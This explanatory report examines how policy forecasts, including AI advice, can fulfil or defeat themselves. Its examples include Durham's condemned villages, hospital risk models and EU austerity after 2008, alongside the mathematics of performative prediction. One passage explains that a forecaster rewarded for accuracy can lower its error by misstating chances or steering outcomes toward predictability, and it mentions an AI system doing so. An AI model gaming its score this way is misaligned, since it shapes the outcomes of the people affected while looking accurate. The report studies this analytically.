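# How AI forecasts used in policy can close off the futures they predict

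## How a forecast can change what it forecasts

Governments use forecasts to plan. Finance ministries estimate how fast an economy will grow, probation services estimate which offenders will reoffend, and town planners estimate which places will gain or lose people. A weather forecast has no effect on the weather, but people act on forecasts about people, and their actions can alter the result. Researchers call a forecast performative when its publication or use changes the chance of the outcome it predicts. Economists and sociologists have argued about the problem since the 1920s. Computer scientists took it up around 2020, as software began to make more of the predictions officials rely on.

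County Durham, in north-east England, provides an example from before the age of software. Most of its villages had grown up around coal mining, and by the mid-twentieth century the coal was running out. In 1951 the county council sorted its settlements into four categories, A to D, largely by their forecast population. It expected the villages in category D to lose many people, so it ruled out major further investment there and proposed to replace houses elsewhere once they became uninhabitable. It first put 114 villages in category D. Pattison, a planner who traced the policy through old newspapers, counts 121 in all.

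The label soon had effects. In 1954 the district council at Bishop Auckland proposed 250 new houses for Witton Park, a former ironworking village, and the county refused. Snowdon (1979), an official who had carried out clearances, reports in his thesis *Condemned to die* that nearly 2,300 houses were demolished in the Bishop Auckland area before the policy changed in the late 1960s.

The forecast alone may not explain the decline of these places. Witton Park's unemployment rate reportedly reached 94% in 1932, nineteen years before the plan, so anyone might have predicted decline. A category D was a decision as well as a forecast, since the planners also considered poor housing and awkward sites and wanted to concentrate services in fewer towns.

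Planners barred new building in the village of Hamsterley Colliery because they expected it to die with its pit, and the ban stayed in place after the case for that forecast had weakened. The pit closed in February 1968. David Watkins, the local MP, described what followed in a House of Commons debate recorded in Hansard (1969). Only 60 of the pit's last 220 men lived in the village, other jobs had appeared, and the expected fall in population had not taken place. The district council applied to replace 50 worn-out prefabricated bungalows with permanent houses. The county council, which had drawn up the plan, supported the application, and nobody gave evidence against it at the public inquiry. The inspector accepted that some of the original reasons had weakened, but he advised refusal because he thought the policy could only work if building stayed concentrated in larger settlements. The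 minister agreed. Hansard (1972) shows that Watkins was still asking for a decision on the village's category in May 1972, four years and two inquiries after the first application. The county moved every village into category A or B in 1977.

### Forecasts that fulfil or defeat themselves

The sociologist Robert Merton gave the Durham pattern its usual name three years before the plan. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, Merton (1948) imagined a sound bank in 1932. A rumour spreads that the bank is insolvent, depositors queue to withdraw their money, and the withdrawals make it insolvent. He defined the self-fulfilling prophecy as a false view of a situation "evoking a new behavior which makes the originally false conception come true". He thought the worst part was that the outcome hides the original error, since the prophet can cite the course of events as proof of having been right from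 the start.

Merton was mainly concerned with racial discrimination. White trade unionists in the United States kept Black workers out of their unions, saying they were strikebreakers. Many of those workers, shut out of other jobs, then took work from employers whose staff were on strike, which seemed to confirm the unionists' claim. As evidence that exclusion had caused the strikebreaking, Merton pointed out that it virtually disappeared in industries where the unions had admitted Black workers. This is suggestive, but he gave no figures, and the unions that admitted Black workers may have differed in other ways from those that did not.

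For Merton, the belief had to be false at the start. Biggs (2011) notes in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, a survey of the research, that this can be hard to establish. If police attack an unruly crowd and the crowd fights back, it is hard to say whether the crowd was "really" violent beforehand. Policy forecasts raise the same difficulty, since most of them concern probabilities. It is simpler to define the terms by the direction of the effect. A self-fulfilling forecast is a performative forecast that makes its predicted outcome more likely, and a self-defeating forecast is one that makes its predicted outcome less likely. Biggs also requires that at least some of the people involved mistake the result for something that would have happened anyway. This report omits that condition because, although it fits Merton's depositors, it would exclude a planner who knows that refusing permission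 for houses will shrink a village.

Merton mentioned self-defeating forecasts only in a footnote, as the "suicidal prophecy". The economist Oskar Morgenstern had already written about them in 1928. According to the summary in *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), he argued that any economic forecast published with authority and reach would set off economic activity that changed the outcome and so invalidated the forecast. He concluded that economic theory and statistics alone could not forecast the economy. In 1954 three economists answered him with proofs that a correct public forecast can exist under certain conditions. Morgenstern's problem also arises with traffic apps, when an app predicts a clear road and drivers switch to that road and fill it.

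In the best-known recent case, Neil Ferguson and colleagues at Imperial College London projected in March 2020 that about 510,000 people in Great Britain would die from covid-19 if nobody took control measures or changed their behaviour. A week later the government ordered a national lockdown, and far fewer people died in the first wave. Critics who treated the gap between projected and actual deaths as a blunder overlooked the projection's assumption that nobody would respond. The gap doesn't measure the projection's influence either, because news from Italian hospitals was also pushing ministers and the public to act.

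A forecast fulfils itself only if someone in a position to act finds it credible and uses it, whatever it concerns responds to that use, and the response brings about the predicted outcome. The response can be merely a change in what gets recorded. If a police force sends extra patrols to a district because it expects crime there, the patrols will probably record more crime, even if the residents behave as before. Most disputes are about whether the response brought about the outcome, because nobody can observe this directly, whereas minutes and budgets contain evidence that people believed and used the forecast.

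### Three routes from forecast to outcome

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, writes that social predictions affect outcomes by informing actions and by changing what individuals expect. Changing expectations is more direct because people can respond to a prediction without an official telling them what to do, as Merton's depositors did and drivers with a traffic app do.

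Officials usually act on a forecast by moving money or attention, as Durham's planners did. Whether this makes the forecast more or less likely to come true depends on what they are trying to do. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works, compares two hospital models. One estimates the risk that a patient will return soon after discharge. Staff arrange extra follow-up care for high-risk patients, and if the care works, the patients stay at home and the prediction fails. The other model estimates the chance of death. A high estimate can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment in favour of supportive care, and the patient then dies. Staff using the first model try to prevent the predicted outcome, while doctors using the second adapt to it, like Durham's planners.

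The death model also shows why a good track record is weak evidence. A forecast is calibrated if its probabilities match frequencies, so that events given a 30% chance happen 30% of the time. If doctors withdrew treatment from every patient with a very high score, nearly all those patients would die, as predicted. The model would look calibrated for them, but the doctors could not learn from the hospital's records how many would have lived with treatment.

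The remaining route is hardwiring, in which a law, contract or procedure triggers a decision automatically when a forecast or rating crosses a threshold. An investment fund's contract may oblige its manager to sell a bond once the bond's credit rating falls below a set grade, even if the manager thinks the rating is wrong. Lending can work the same way. Fybish and Susnjak describe a bank that charges a high interest rate to an applicant with a high predicted risk of default, which adds to the applicant's burden and can itself cause the default. If software sets the rate from the risk score, nobody at the bank has to believe that applicant's score, though someone had to trust scores in general when writing the rule.

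The ways a forecast can change what it forecasts often combine. At Hamsterley Colliery, an expectation about the pit became a planning category, which then became a settled policy that outlasted the expectation.

### Fulfilment, persistence and lost options

Arguments about forecasts in government tend to conflate three claims: that a forecast caused its own outcome, that the present situation persists, and that options have been lost. Evidence for one of these claims may not be evidence for another.

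Merton's bank was flourishing until the rumour spread, and the rumour fulfilled itself by destroying the status quo. A self-fulfilling forecast of recession or war would do the same. A self-fulfilling forecast preserves the present only if it predicts that things will stay roughly as they are. A self-defeating forecast may also preserve the present, as the readmission model does when it keeps discharged patients out of hospital. Evidence that advisory forecasts often fulfil themselves is therefore not enough to show that they entrench the status quo. The forecasts would also have to lean towards no change, and researchers have to test AI forecasters for that separately.

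Most institutions that exist this year will exist next year, so a forecaster who predicts that an institution will survive will usually be right without having influenced the outcome.

Lock-in is a state in which acting on a forecast has made the alternatives costly, impossible or invisible in the data. It can happen whether or not the forecast comes true. Demolition makes the alternatives costly. Hamsterley Colliery suffered a milder lock-in even though, on Watkins's account, the forecast was wrong. The people stayed after the pit closed, but they still could not have their 50 houses. Alternatives become invisible when a decision prevents the evidence from arising. Fybish and Susnjak give the example of a lender whose later data include only the loans it approved. If the lender turns an applicant away, the prediction that the applicant would default on that loan can neither come true nor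 turn out false, and the next model learns from records that leave such applicants out.

### The forecasts at issue

Some of the forecasts that governments now use as advice are scores for individuals. Prison and probation staff in England and Wales, for example, use the Offender Assessment System to estimate how likely a person is to reoffend, and they draw on the results in court reports and sentence plans. In April 2025 the campaign group Statewatch reported that staff were assessing more than 1,300 people a day with it.

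Other forecasts cover a whole economy. In March 2025 the UK's official forecaster, the Office for Budget Responsibility, projected that on existing plans the government would miss its target for the current budget by £4.1 billion in 2029–30. The government responded with welfare and other spending cuts that restored its previous margin of £9.9 billion. This comes close to hardwiring, because the target bound ministers to a number in a forecast. But ministers chose the cuts themselves, and that summer they dropped a large part of the welfare cuts after a revolt by their own MPs.

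The newest kind of forecast is an AI system's answer to a question about events, given as a probability or a paragraph of advice. In August 2025 the Swedish prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the newspaper *Dagens industri* that he quite often used AI services for a second opinion, asking for instance what others had done and whether to consider the opposite course. He was not asking for forecasts in the strict sense, but advice on what to do usually includes some view of what will happen.

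In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, two of Morgenstern's critics, argued that public predictions can alter events and private ones cannot. An AI system's private answer to a prime minister fits this distinction badly, because it can alter a good deal. It is also harder to study. Official economic forecasts are published and reoffending scores are kept on file, but a chat with an AI system may leave no public trace.

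### What would have happened otherwise

According to Biggs, a forecast is self-fulfilling, rather than simply right, if a different belief would have changed the outcome. If a teacher expects a pupil to do well and the pupil does, the expectation may have led to better teaching, or the teacher may have recognised talent. Both explanations fit the same facts. But if the pupil would have done well even had the teacher thought them mediocre, the expectation did not cause the success.

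The effect of a policy forecast can be tested by comparing it with a different forecast or with no forecast. Changing only the number isolates its effect. Removing the forecast tests whether the practice of forecasting matters, but this comparison is easy to get wrong because officials without a score still make predictions from their own hunches, which may be just as self-fulfilling.

Biggs reviews several ways to test whether a belief brought about its own fulfilment. Experimenters can assign beliefs at random, for example by telling teachers that certain randomly chosen pupils have unusual potential. He regards the measured effects as a lower bound, because people in experiments are often suspicious and hold the planted belief less firmly than a real one. Where experiments are impossible, researchers can use records over time to see whether teachers' expectations predict pupils' later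 results after accounting for earlier ones. Economic historians have used a cruder method for bank failures, predicting them from the banks' finances and outside shocks and treating panic as a plausible cause of those left unexplained. But any cause the historians failed to measure will also look like panic.

Two villages in County Durham allow a rough comparison. In 1949 two government planners recommended emptying Witton Park and nearby Escomb and returning the land to farming. Both villages fought the idea at a public inquiry in the 1950s. Escomb won a reprieve in 1957, but Witton Park stayed in category D. The county's 1964 review allowed a limited number of new houses at Escomb and none at Witton Park. A district planner wrote in 1977 that only a skeleton of Witton Park remained. Comparing the villages is a better test than counting demolitions, but the reprieve was not given at random.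 Whoever spared Escomb presumably thought it had better prospects, and may have been right.

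## What the mathematics shows about forecasts that affect their own outcomes

Economists answered Morgenstern in two 1954 papers that needed fairly mild conditions. In *The Predictability of Social Events*, Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) studied the price of a commodity whose suppliers react to the published price forecast. Herbert Simon studied elections, where a published forecast may draw voters towards the likely winner (a bandwagon effect) or the likely loser (an underdog effect).

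### Whether a correct public forecast exists

All three economists treated the outcome as a function of the forecast. If a forecaster publishes P, the outcome is R(P), where R is the response function. The forecast is correct if R(P) = P, and mathematicians call such a P a fixed point.

Suppose a candidate would win 60% of the vote if nobody published a forecast, and every point by which a published forecast exceeds 50% lowers her share by half a point, because some supporters stay at home. If a pollster publishes 60%, she wins 55%. If he then publishes 55%, she wins 57.5%. But if he publishes 56.7%, she wins 56.7%, so the forecast is right even though her supporters reacted to it.

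At least one forecast will match the outcome it leads to if the outcome has upper and lower limits and the response function, which gives the outcome for each forecast, is continuous, meaning that it has no sudden jumps. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner prove this with a drawing. They put the forecast on the horizontal side of a square and the outcome on the vertical side, and draw the diagonal on which the two are equal. The response function starts on the left edge, on or above the diagonal, and ends on the right edge, on or below it. An unbroken line between those points that stays inside the square must touch the diagonal, and the forecast at that point is correct. Votes come in whole numbers, so the response function for an election isn't strictly continuous, but the rounding hardly matters in a large electorate.

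A correct forecast can exist without anybody being able to find it, so Grunberg and Modigliani were too optimistic when they concluded that the main difficulties of social prediction are those of private prediction, which economists already faced. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that the forecaster must know the whole response function, including how far people will believe the forecast. If the candidate's supporters are half as responsive as the pollster assumes, the correct forecast is 58%, not his 56.7%. Palacio-Vera also describes the economist Rothschild's 1964 extension of the price model, in which the market price never settles if the public forecast is even slightly wrong.

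Later economists disagreed about how often a correct forecast exists. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist even in otherwise well-behaved model economies, unless the forecaster relies on a very narrow class of data. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, still held that at least one correct forecast exists in most self-defeating cases.

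There may also be several correct forecasts. Palacio-Vera's own model has people he calls hermits, who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, and trackers, who do the same as others. Drivers avoiding a traffic jam are hermits, and depositors in a bank run are trackers. He finds that with enough hermits, a correct public forecast is possible wherever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster does not know how much people will believe it. When everyone is a tracker and believes the forecaster completely, a correct public forecast is possible even where a correct private one is not. Merton's bank fits the second case, because a forecaster whom all the depositors trusted could correctly announce either a run or calm.

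### A region that gets money if it looks promising

Official decisions often depend on thresholds, which produce the jumps that the 1954 proofs rule out. In Perdomo's example, school counsellors give extra attention to students whose predicted chances fall below a fixed level.

In an invented example, a government funds a region's development plan if the forecast probability of success is at least 0.5. Regions succeed with probability 0.8 if funded and 0.3 if not. If a forecaster publishes 0.3 for many similar regions, none get money and 30% succeed. If she publishes 0.8, they all get money and 80% succeed. Both forecasts are calibrated because they match the results. A correct forecast always exists if the probability of success varies continuously with the published forecast, but continuity isn't necessary. Here the probability jumps from 0.3 to 0.8 when the forecast reaches 0.5, and there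 are still two correct forecasts (fixed points).

The modern framework for such cases comes from *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020), the first paper in a field that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner later surveyed. In ordinary machine learning, a model learns from a fixed body of data. *Performative Prediction* replaces the fixed data with a distribution map, which assigns to each forecasting rule the pattern of cases and outcomes that results from using it. For the regions, the map has only two values, a 30% success rate for every forecast below 0.5 and an 80% success rate for every other forecast.

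A forecasting rule's performative risk is its average error on the data that its own use produces. For a rule θ that produces data D(θ), the risk is PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], where Z is a case drawn from D(θ), ℓ measures the error and E takes the average. θ affects the risk twice, because the rule both makes the forecasts and shapes the data. For forecasts of success or failure, a common measure of error is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. If the true chance of success is q and the forecast is p, the expected squared error is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The first term is error that no forecaster can avoid while the chance stays at q, and the second is the error added by forecasting the wrong chance.

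The table gives the expected squared error of both forecasts on both sets of outcomes.

| Outcomes observed | Error of forecasting 0.3 | Error of forecasting 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| After publishing 0.3 (no money, 30% succeed) | 0.21 | 0.46 |
| After publishing 0.8 (money, 80% succeed) | 0.41 | 0.16 |

A rule is performatively stable if no other rule has lower error on the data produced by using the first rule. Both forecasts are stable, since each has the lowest error in its own row. A rule is performatively optimal if it has the lowest error when each rule is scored on the data its own use would produce. Here the optimal forecast is 0.8, with an error of 0.16 against 0.21 for the other.

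Retraining cannot move the forecaster from the worse forecast to the better one. If she starts from a guess of 0.49, the regions get nothing, 30% succeed, and she revises the forecast to 0.3. Every later round of data confirms 0.3. If she had started from 0.50, the regions would have been funded and she would have ended at 0.8. Starting from 0.49 locks her in, because her records then contain only unfunded regions and cannot show how funded ones would do. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because nothing heard there challenges what the listener already believes.

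They also split the effect of changing a rule into learning, which means fitting present conditions better, and steering, which means moving conditions to where the rule fits. If a forecaster now publishing 0.3 switches to 0.8, her error on present data rises from 0.21 to 0.46. Steering then reduces the error by 0.30, because the money arrives and the regions improve. She can calculate the rise from data she already has, but to measure the reduction she must first publish a forecast that all her evidence contradicts.

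Stability is much easier to check than optimality. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues explain in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) that a forecaster can test a rule for stability by refitting it to the data it has produced, but to show that a rule is optimal she has to know what data every other rule would have produced. In general, neither property implies the other.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues found conditions under which retraining leads to a single stable rule from any starting point. The error measure must be smooth and strongly convex (roughly, bowl-shaped), as squared error is, and the data must not react too strongly to changes in the rule. For a single forecast scored by squared error, a one-point change in the forecast must move the outcome by less than one point. The election example meets this condition, since a one-point change moves the vote by half a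 point. A pollster who published the last result each time would halve his distance from the correct forecast at every round. The regions example does not meet it, because raising the forecast from 0.49 to 0.50 shifts the success rate by fifty points. The same paper shows that stable and optimal rules are close together when the reaction is weak, so a forecaster who keeps retraining does nearly as well as possible.

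### When accuracy rewards failure

In the example so far, the most accurate forecast also helps the regions, but that depends on the probabilities chosen. Suppose an unfunded region succeeds with chance 0.05 instead of 0.3. The gloomy forecast is then 0.05 and has an expected squared error of 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475, while the hopeful forecast's error is still 0.16. A forecaster paid for accuracy would do better to publish 0.05, and 95% of the regions would fail.

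Squared error is lowest when outcomes are nearly certain, whether good or bad. The pessimistic forecast therefore becomes the more accurate one once the chance of success without funding drops below 0.2. But funding helps more as that chance falls. It raises the success rate by fifty percentage points in the original example and by seventy-five in the altered one, where the more accurate forecast leads to no funding. A forecaster scored on how many regions succeeded would publish 0.8 in both cases, though such a score has its own problems.

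A forecaster may gain by misstating the chance of an event. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin whose chance of heads rises a little with the forecast. If the chance is 0.65 plus a tenth of the forecast, a forecast of 0.722 is correct, since the coin then lands heads 72.2% of the time. But a forecast of 0.75 has a slightly lower expected squared error, 0.2000 against 0.2006, even though the coin then lands heads only 72.5% of the time. Overstating the chance makes the coin a little more predictable, which reduces the expected error by more than the misstatement adds. Squared error is a proper scoring rule, meaning that it rewards honest reporting when the forecast does not affect the outcome, but here the forecast does affect it. *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, an essay on AI systems that answer questions about the future, notes that a system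 maximising such a score may avoid a fixed point, a forecast that remains correct once published, even where one exists.

### Forecasts that drive outcomes away from themselves

Under the opposite funding rule, the government gives a rescue package to regions with a forecast below 0.5, and they succeed with chance 0.8. The other regions get nothing and succeed with chance 0.3. No single forecast is right, because 80% of regions succeed if the forecaster publishes anything below 0.5, and 30% succeed if she publishes 0.5 or more. Each time she retrains, her forecast switches between 0.3 and 0.8. In a more extreme example by Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, a low forecast guarantees success and a high one guarantees failure, so the retrained forecast alternates between 1 and 0.

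This is a pure case of Morgenstern's problem, but a forecaster who may randomise can get round it. She publishes a number just under 0.5, say 0.499, for a randomly chosen 40% of regions, and 0.5 for the other 60%. The regions given 0.499 are rescued and succeed 80% of the time, and the others succeed 30% of the time. The overall success rate is therefore 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.5, almost exactly the average forecast.

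Whether these forecasts count as calibrated depends on how finely an auditor groups them. An auditor who puts all forecasts between 0.45 and 0.55 in one band will find nothing wrong, but separating 0.499 from 0.5 shows success rates of 80% and 30%. The forecasts also don't help anyone tell which regions will do well, and a minister might find it hard to defend choosing which regions to rescue by lottery.

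The 1954 proofs gave no way to find a correct forecast, but Perdomo (2025) proved that calibrated forecasts can always be found efficiently, even when small changes in the forecast cause abrupt changes in the outcome. Perdomo's procedure starts from algorithms for a harder problem, in which an opponent chooses every outcome after seeing the forecast. One of these algorithms keeps a running total of past errors, giving most weight to errors made on similar cases with similar forecasts. Each time, it looks for a forecast at which past overestimates and underestimates cancel. If it finds none, it publishes 0 or 1, whichever would offset the imbalance. The average error shrinks over time whatever the opponent does. For each new case, the final forecaster randomly picks one of the rules used along the way.

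The resulting forecasts can match outcomes both overall and within many groups of people at once. In the worked cases, the tests they pass must vary continuously with the forecast, so an auditor who treats forecasts of 0.499 and 0.5 differently can still find errors in them.

Finding the forecasts takes a lot of trial and error on real cases. Perdomo's bound on the error falls with the square root of the number of forecasts. The mildest test is whether the average forecast matches the average outcome, and the bound requires about 25,000 forecasts to guarantee a gap of no more than five percentage points with 95% confidence. Fewer may be enough in practice, because the bound covers the worst case. For thirty annual forecasts of an economy, the bound exceeds 1, which guarantees nothing because forecasts and outcomes both lie between 0 and 1. The algorithm also has to learn each outcome before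 making the next forecast. A probation service may score 25,000 people in a few weeks, but it would wait a year or more to learn who reoffended.

Calibration of this kind also has limited value, as Perdomo shows. He proves that his calibrated forecasts are performatively stable, because when forecasts match the outcomes they produce, no rival among the rules tested can score better on those outcomes. But the forecasts need not be optimal. In his counterexample, the outcome follows the forecast almost exactly. If the forecast p is 0.5 or lower, the chance of success is p + 0.01, and if it is higher, the chance is p − 0.01. No single forecast equals the chance it produces, so the forecaster publishes 0.5 half the time and a number slightly above 0.5 the other half. Her forecasts then pass every continuous test to any desired precision. Half the cases succeed, but her expected squared error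 is about 0.25, as bad as any forecast can do in this setting.

The forecaster could have reduced the error to 0.01 by publishing a forecast of 0, after which 1% of cases succeed, or a forecast of 1, after which 99% succeed. If the cases were regions, her choice would determine whether nearly all of them succeeded or nearly all failed, yet the two forecasts would be equally accurate.

### Accurate models that do harm

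In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) ask whether the usual checks on a medical prediction model would reveal that it was harming patients. They imagine a hospital that has always given palliative radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer. Because the treatment has side effects, the hospital decides to keep it for the patients likely to live longest, and builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital is now withholding it from the patients who would benefit more.

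An invented example shows why the usual check fails. Half the patients have slow-growing tumours, and 60% of them survive six months with or without radiotherapy. Of the other half, 40% survive with radiotherapy and 20% without it. Withdrawing radiotherapy lowers overall survival from 50% to 40%, but it raises the model's discrimination, the standard measure of how well it tells survivors from non-survivors, from 0.60 to 0.71. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a higher score than a randomly chosen non-survivor, with ties counting half.

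van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling when its discrimination holds steady or improves after doctors start using it. This is narrower than the usual meaning and has nothing to do with whether the model does good. If a hospital begins treating high-risk patients whom it used to leave untreated, and the treatment helps them, then the gap between high-risk and low-risk patients narrows and discrimination falls. An official who monitored only that number might withdraw a helpful model and keep a harmful one.

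Calibration gives a better warning in the radiotherapy case, because the model had predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20% survive after the change. But the warning disappears once the model is retrained. The updated version predicts 20%, which matches the records, and is stable in the same way as the forecast of 0.3 for unfunded regions.

van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that a model which is calibrated on past data, and stays calibrated without updating once doctors use it, has changed nothing that matters. Each group of patients either gets the same treatment as before or gets a different treatment that makes no difference. The reasoning is short. If the model's 40% was right before and is right now, the group's survival has not moved.

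The proof assumes a simple hospital where the treatment, the outcome and the single patient feature used by the model are all yes-or-no. Before the model was introduced, either every patient was treated or none was. Afterwards, only patients who score above a threshold are treated, and the mix of patients stays the same. Real models use many features, so different kinds of patient can share a score. If a new policy raises the chance of survival by 20 percentage points for half the patients with a score of 40% and lowers it by 20 for the other half, the group's survival rate stays at 40%. The model then looks calibrated both before and after the change, even though the change has saved some people and killed others. The paper leaves such cases to later work.

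This result proves only that a model which remains calibrated has left outcomes as they were, not that accurate advisers preserve the status quo. It gives no estimate of how many models remain calibrated, and a hospital that used a model well would expect the model's original predictions to fail. The result is also consistent with Perdomo's, which concerns calibration only on the outcomes that follow a forecast. For example, if regions had never had money, a forecaster who switched to 0.8 would be calibrated afterwards and would have changed outcomes a great deal.

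The same past records can also support opposite decisions. *2-Step Agent* (2026), a study of how a rational decision-maker learns from AI advice, gives an example with two possible histories. In one, doctors on average set a treatment one unit above a reference level, and each extra unit improved the patient's result by one. In the other, they set it one unit below, and each extra unit worsened the result by one. Either way, patients ended up one unit better off than their condition alone would suggest, so the same formula predicts their results with perfect calibration. A doctor who assumes the wrong history can take a calibrated prediction as evidence that a helpful treatment does harm, and withhold it. In this example, telling the doctor how much treatment past patients received solves the problem.

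### How strong the effect is

All the results above take the response to a forecast as given. The chances of 0.8 and 0.3 were made up, and so was the half point that the candidate lost for each point of the forecast. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues tested their retraining methods on real credit records, but they wrote the borrowers' reaction themselves, as a formula for how far applicants would alter details such as their number of credit lines. Their simulation therefore tests the retraining methods but provides no evidence about how borrowers behave.

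The basic framework also ignores the effects of past rules. It assumes that a rule produces the same data whenever it is used, so a government that abandoned the 0.3 forecast would get its 80% success rate at once. Witton Park's demolished houses could not have been restored that quickly. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe extensions in which past rules affect present conditions, but the simple examples understate any lock-in caused by lasting damage.

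The theory does define the quantity to measure, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call performative power. It is the largest average change in people's outcomes that a forecaster could cause through any action open to it. They note that Morgenstern had already expected a monopoly forecast to have more influence than one of several competing forecasts. A forecaster with no performative power can only learn about the world as it is. In the regions example, performative power is large because changing the forecast moves the chance of success by fifty percentage points.

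Ordinary records are a poor guide to how much a forecast changes its own outcome. If a rule always gives the same forecast for the same kind of case, and its forecasts vary smoothly from case to case, an analyst may be unable to separate the influence of the forecast from that of the facts behind it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner say that it helps if the forecaster records every forecast and adds some randomness. Withholding the forecast from some cases would test its effect directly, though Fybish and Susnjak warn that this raises ethical problems when the forecast would have led to treatment. They also cite medical research in which self-fulfilling predictions in resuscitation decisions affected survival. The effect is therefore real in at least one setting, but this research doesn't show how large it would be in a finance ministry.

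van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a trial in which chance decides which doctors see the model's predictions, followed by a comparison of their patients' results. A probation service or a school system could do the same with its staff. For a national growth forecast there is no such trial, because everyone in the country lives with the same forecast and the same budget.

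## Growth estimates and austerity in Europe after 2008

Economists study the influence of growth forecasts without trials, by comparing countries or building models, and have done both for the euro area after the 2008 financial crisis. Governments there began cutting their budgets in 2010, while the recovery was still weak, and a second recession followed. In spring 2018 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) still expected the area's output in 2022 to be about 15% below its pre-crisis trend.

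Fatás (2018), in *Fiscal Policy, Potential Output and the Shifting Goalposts*, blames part of Europe's lost output after 2008 on official estimates. He argues that officials mistook a temporary slump for a permanent loss of capacity and cut spending in response, and that the cuts made some of the loss permanent.

### How a lower estimate became a demand for cuts

Potential output is what an economy can produce without pushing up inflation. Nobody can observe it, so the European Commission calculates it from a country's capital and from estimates of its normal employment and productivity. To estimate normal employment, the Commission needs the normal unemployment rate, at which wage inflation stays steady. It infers this rate by running past unemployment figures through a statistical filter. Heimberger and Kapeller (2016), in *The performativity of potential output*, explain that the filter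 gives heavy weight to the latest data. When unemployment jumps in a recession, the estimate of normal unemployment therefore rises too, and the estimate of potential output falls.

Officials call the difference between actual and potential output the output gap. They use it to work out how much of a budget deficit comes from the slump and should disappear with it. What remains is the structural deficit. Leaving out one-off items such as bank rescues, the formula is

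structural balance = actual balance − ε × output gap,

where ε, about 0.5 on average in the EU, is the improvement in the budget when output rises by 1% relative to potential. Take an invented country with a deficit of 6% of GDP and output 6% below potential. Its structural deficit is 3%. If officials lower their estimate of potential output so that the gap shrinks to 2%, the structural deficit becomes 5%, although the government has not spent a euro more.

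Between the 2005 and 2024 reforms of the EU's fiscal rules, officials judged national budgets mainly by their structural balance. A country that missed its target had to improve its structural balance by 0.5% of GDP a year. The Fiscal Compact, a treaty that limited structural deficits to 0.5% of GDP, or 1% for countries with low debt, took effect in January 2013, too late to explain the first budget cuts.

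Heimberger and Kapeller reran the Commission's model for Spain to see how much the unemployment estimate mattered. In autumn 2007, the Commission expected normal unemployment in Spain to be 8.2% in 2009. In autumn 2011, after Spain's housing boom had collapsed, it raised its estimate for 2009 to 14.2%. This change alone lowered the estimate of Spain's potential output by €45.5 billion, or about 4%, and raised the estimate of its deficit, adjusted for the slump, from 6.9% to 8.9% of GDP. At the standard pace, removing the extra two points would take four years.

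Like the UK's budget target, these rules came close to hardwiring estimates into policy, but the Commission still had to turn its estimates into recommendations, and governments negotiated over what counted as a one-off measure.

### The loop step by step

Fatás considers a government that wants to keep its debt constant as a share of GDP. If it believes the economy has permanently lost some output, it also expects to permanently lose the tax on that output, so it cuts spending by the tax share, τ, times the forecast loss. This reduces output further by the multiplier, μ, times the cut, which equals μτ times the forecast loss.

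Suppose the slump is in fact temporary and officials ignore or underestimate the multiplier. Output falls by more than they expected, and they treat part of the extra fall as permanent too. They lower their estimate of potential output again and make a second round of cuts. The smaller estimated output gap also makes the cuts look less harmful, since the economy seems to be working closer to capacity.

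Fatás writes the total fall in output after the first round as (1 + μ) times the forecast loss, which appears to omit the tax share. His own equations give (1 + μτ) times the forecast loss, where μ is the multiplier and τ is the tax share. With a forecast loss of 4%, a multiplier of 1.5 and a tax share of 0.5, his printed formula gives a fall of 10%, and the corrected one gives 7%. His later calculations include the tax share, so the slip does not affect them.

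Hysteresis, the lasting damage a temporary slump does to an economy's capacity, prevents output from recovering fully. For instance, firms that put off investment and research during a slump don't necessarily make it up later. Without hysteresis, output would eventually recover and officials would see their mistake. Fatás assumes that a fixed fraction, η, of the temporary fall in output becomes permanent.

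These numbers are invented to show the size of each step. Officials forecast a permanent loss of 4% of GDP, the tax share is 0.5 and the multiplier is 1.5. They treat half of each further fall in GDP as permanent, but only a fifth is.

| Round | Newly forecast permanent loss (% of GDP) | Spending cut | Further fall in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| Second | 1.50 | 0.75 | 1.13 |
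| Third | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| All later rounds | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Total | 6.40 | 3.20 | 4.80 |

Each round is 0.375 times the size of the one before (0.5 × 1.5 × 0.5), so the loop dies out. By the end, officials believe the economy has permanently lost 6.4% of GDP. The cuts have actually caused a permanent loss of a fifth of 4.8%, or about 1%. The original forecast of a 4% loss is therefore only partly self-fulfilling, since it caused roughly a quarter of that loss.

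Fatás gets a larger fraction, 0.36 to 0.50, by multiplying his own figures for the tax share (0.4), the multiplier (1.8) and hysteresis (0.5 to 0.7). The first round of cuts alone would therefore make a third to a half of a mistaken forecast come true. He regards this as a lower bound because it leaves out later rounds and any lasting damage from the slump itself. In a short account of the work, he calls the process "self-fulfilling pessimism". The journal version, *Fiscal Policy, Potential Output, and the Shifting Goalposts* (2019), is more careful and describes the cuts as validating the forecasts "in part".

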